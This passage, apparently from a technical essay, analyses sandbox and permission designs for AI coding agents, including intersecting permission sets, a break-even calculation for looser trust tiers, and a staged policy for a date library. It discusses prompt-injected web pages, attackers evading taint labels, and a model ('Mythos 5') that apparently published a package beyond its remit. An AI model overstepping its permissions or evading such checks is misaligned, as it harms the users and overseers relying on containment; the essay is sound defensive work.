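All ten of Wang and Zheng's policy checks gave the intended result, and `pytest` worked once they granted access to temporary folders. These were simple tests of permitted and forbidden operations, with no attacker trying to get around the limits. Sandlock limits what each stage can do but doesn't check what passes through the pipe, so a compromised first stage can still send harmful data to the second. Whoever divides up the job also has to do it sensibly, because separate limits offer little protection if the same stage needs private data, an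 open network connection and untrusted text.

### Combining the limits

Origin and effect limits can work together if origin can only take permissions away. AgentKernel, the design by Zou and colleagues that restricts tools according to the labels on an agent's inputs, combines permissions in this way:

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context)

Each *S* is a set of permissions, and the code gets only those that appear in all three. The developer sets the most that the agent could ever do, the operator allows some or all of that, and the context can reduce it further.

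Suppose an agent's developer allows editing the project, writing temporary files, downloading packages and using the publishing key. The operator allows everything except using the key. After the agent reads the web page, the context allows only temporary files and downloads, so the setup script gets those two permissions. If the harness loses the page's label, the script can also edit the project, but it still can't use the key. The operator's choice therefore limits the damage from a labelling mistake.

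AgentKernel calculates these permissions before each tool call and installs them in the kernel before the tool starts. Programs the tool launches have the same limits. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that wrong labels can lead to permissions that are too broad, and they have not yet measured the design's speed or security under realistic conditions.

This arrangement makes origin safer to use but less useful, because a team that wants tiers to save time needs origin to loosen the limits for trusted code. Whether loosening them is worthwhile depends on how much time it saves and how much harm mislabelled code could then do.

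### What a looser tier has to save

Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands and 10 of them are hostile. The harness sends code labelled trusted to a loose tier and everything else to a strict one. Its labels miss 6.5% of hostile runs, which is the share of real flows that NeuroTaint missed in its main test. On average, the number of hostile runs that reach the loose tier is

10 × 0.065 = 0.65

Suppose also that 6,000 harmless runs qualify for the loose tier and that each saves two minutes:

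6,000 × 2 minutes = 200 hours

The tiers break even when the expected harm equals the time saved. If *H* is the average harm from one missed run, measured in hours of work, then

0.65 × *H* = 200, so *H* ≈ 308 hours

That is nearly eight working weeks. If the loose tier offers only faster access to a shared package store, a missed run would probably do less harm than this, so tiers would be worthwhile. If it gives access to the key that publishes the library, one missed run could affect everyone who installs the next version and could easily do more harm.

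These figures are illustrative, and the calculation makes several assumptions:

- The strict tier stops every hostile run, and the loose tier stops none.
- Creating and checking the labels costs nothing.
- Time is the only benefit, so tasks that would fail outright in the strict tier don't count.
- The team cares only about average harm, although one very large loss could be worse for it than many small ones.
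- Attackers don't change their behaviour in response to the tiers.

Changing the assumptions can move the result a long way:

| Change to the example | Hours saved | Extra successful attacks | Break-even harm per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.65 | 308 hours |
| The strict tier stops only 80% of hostile runs | 200 | 0.52 | 385 hours |
| Label creep leaves only 600 harmless runs in the loose tier | 20 | 0.65 | 31 hours |
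| Better strict limits reduce the saving to 30 seconds per run | 50 | 0.65 | 77 hours |
| Attackers evade the labels half the time | 200 | 5 | 40 hours |
| Attackers always evade the labels | 200 | 10 | 20 hours |
| Attackers always evade them and make ten times as many attempts | 200 | 100 | 2 hours |

Origin tiers look better when the strict tier is leaky, because code moved out of it loses less protection. That is a reason to fix the strict tier before comparing origin tiers with a single strict sandbox.

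The comparison should also use the best uniform sandbox the team could build. Much of the two-minute delay might come from blocked downloads that a package store inside the sandbox would fix for all code. Only the remaining delay would then count in favor of tiers.

Adaptive attackers make the largest difference. The 6.5% figure comes from a benchmark whose attacks weren't designed to evade the labels. Even if the rate stayed the same and each attempt were independent, an attacker with ten attempts would have a 49% chance of getting at least one into the loose tier. In practice, the attempts wouldn't be independent, because an attacker who found a wording that worked would use it again. Anyone can file an issue or publish a web page, so the attacker may also control how many attempts to make.

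Attackers would also have more reason to try to get their code into the looser tier, since it has the valuable permissions. A team can't know how often it will miss attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it can choose which permissions the looser tier grants. Tiers are therefore most worthwhile for permissions that save a lot of time and would do little damage if an attacker got them.

### A policy for the date library

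A team could combine the three approaches by setting a strict baseline for generated code, tightening the limits after the agent reads untrusted text, and loosening them only where a person has approved the exact code. The tests described here cover many parts of this combination, but none covers all of it.

The harness would run everything in one microVM and discard it after the session. It would then never have to move a running program behind a stronger boundary, and would change only the permissions inside the microVM. The team endorses one reviewed commit and the exact versions of the packages it uses. Text from that commit counts as trusted, but web pages, issue reports and new packages don't.

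| Step | What the harness knows | What the code can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run `pytest` | All the files and packages match the endorsed versions | Read the project and use the team's test database |
| 2. Run the helper script | The model wrote it before reading anything untrusted | Change a copy of the project and download from the team's package server |
| 3. Read the web page | No code runs | The harness records the exposure |
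| 4. Run the setup script | The model wrote it after reading the page | Write to a new temporary folder and download approved packages |
| 5. Run `pytest` again | A test file and a package no longer match | Read a copy of the project and write test results, with no network or database |

The helper script in step 2 gets the strict floor even though nobody has injected anything. It can download packages but can't upload them, so a model behaving as Mythos 5 did couldn't publish one. In step 5, the mismatch with the endorsed versions is enough reason to withhold the database, whoever is responsible for the changes.

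The policy is least convenient at step 5, where tests that need the database will fail until the developer has reviewed the edit and the package. The team could avoid most of these delays by giving every run a disposable database filled with invented data. The first run would then no longer need special access, so the team could drop this part of the origin rule.

After the review, the developer endorses the new commit and the new package version, and the next session starts from those. The harness shouldn't let the model request looser limits partway through a task, since a web page could prompt the request. The endorsement has to include a fingerprint of the contents, so that it doesn't cover later changes to the package.

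The developer may still endorse a malicious package, just as the security company trusted PyPI. The package would then run with access to the test database but not to the publishing key. Only the release script needs that key, and a person can start that script on a separate machine that the agent can't access.
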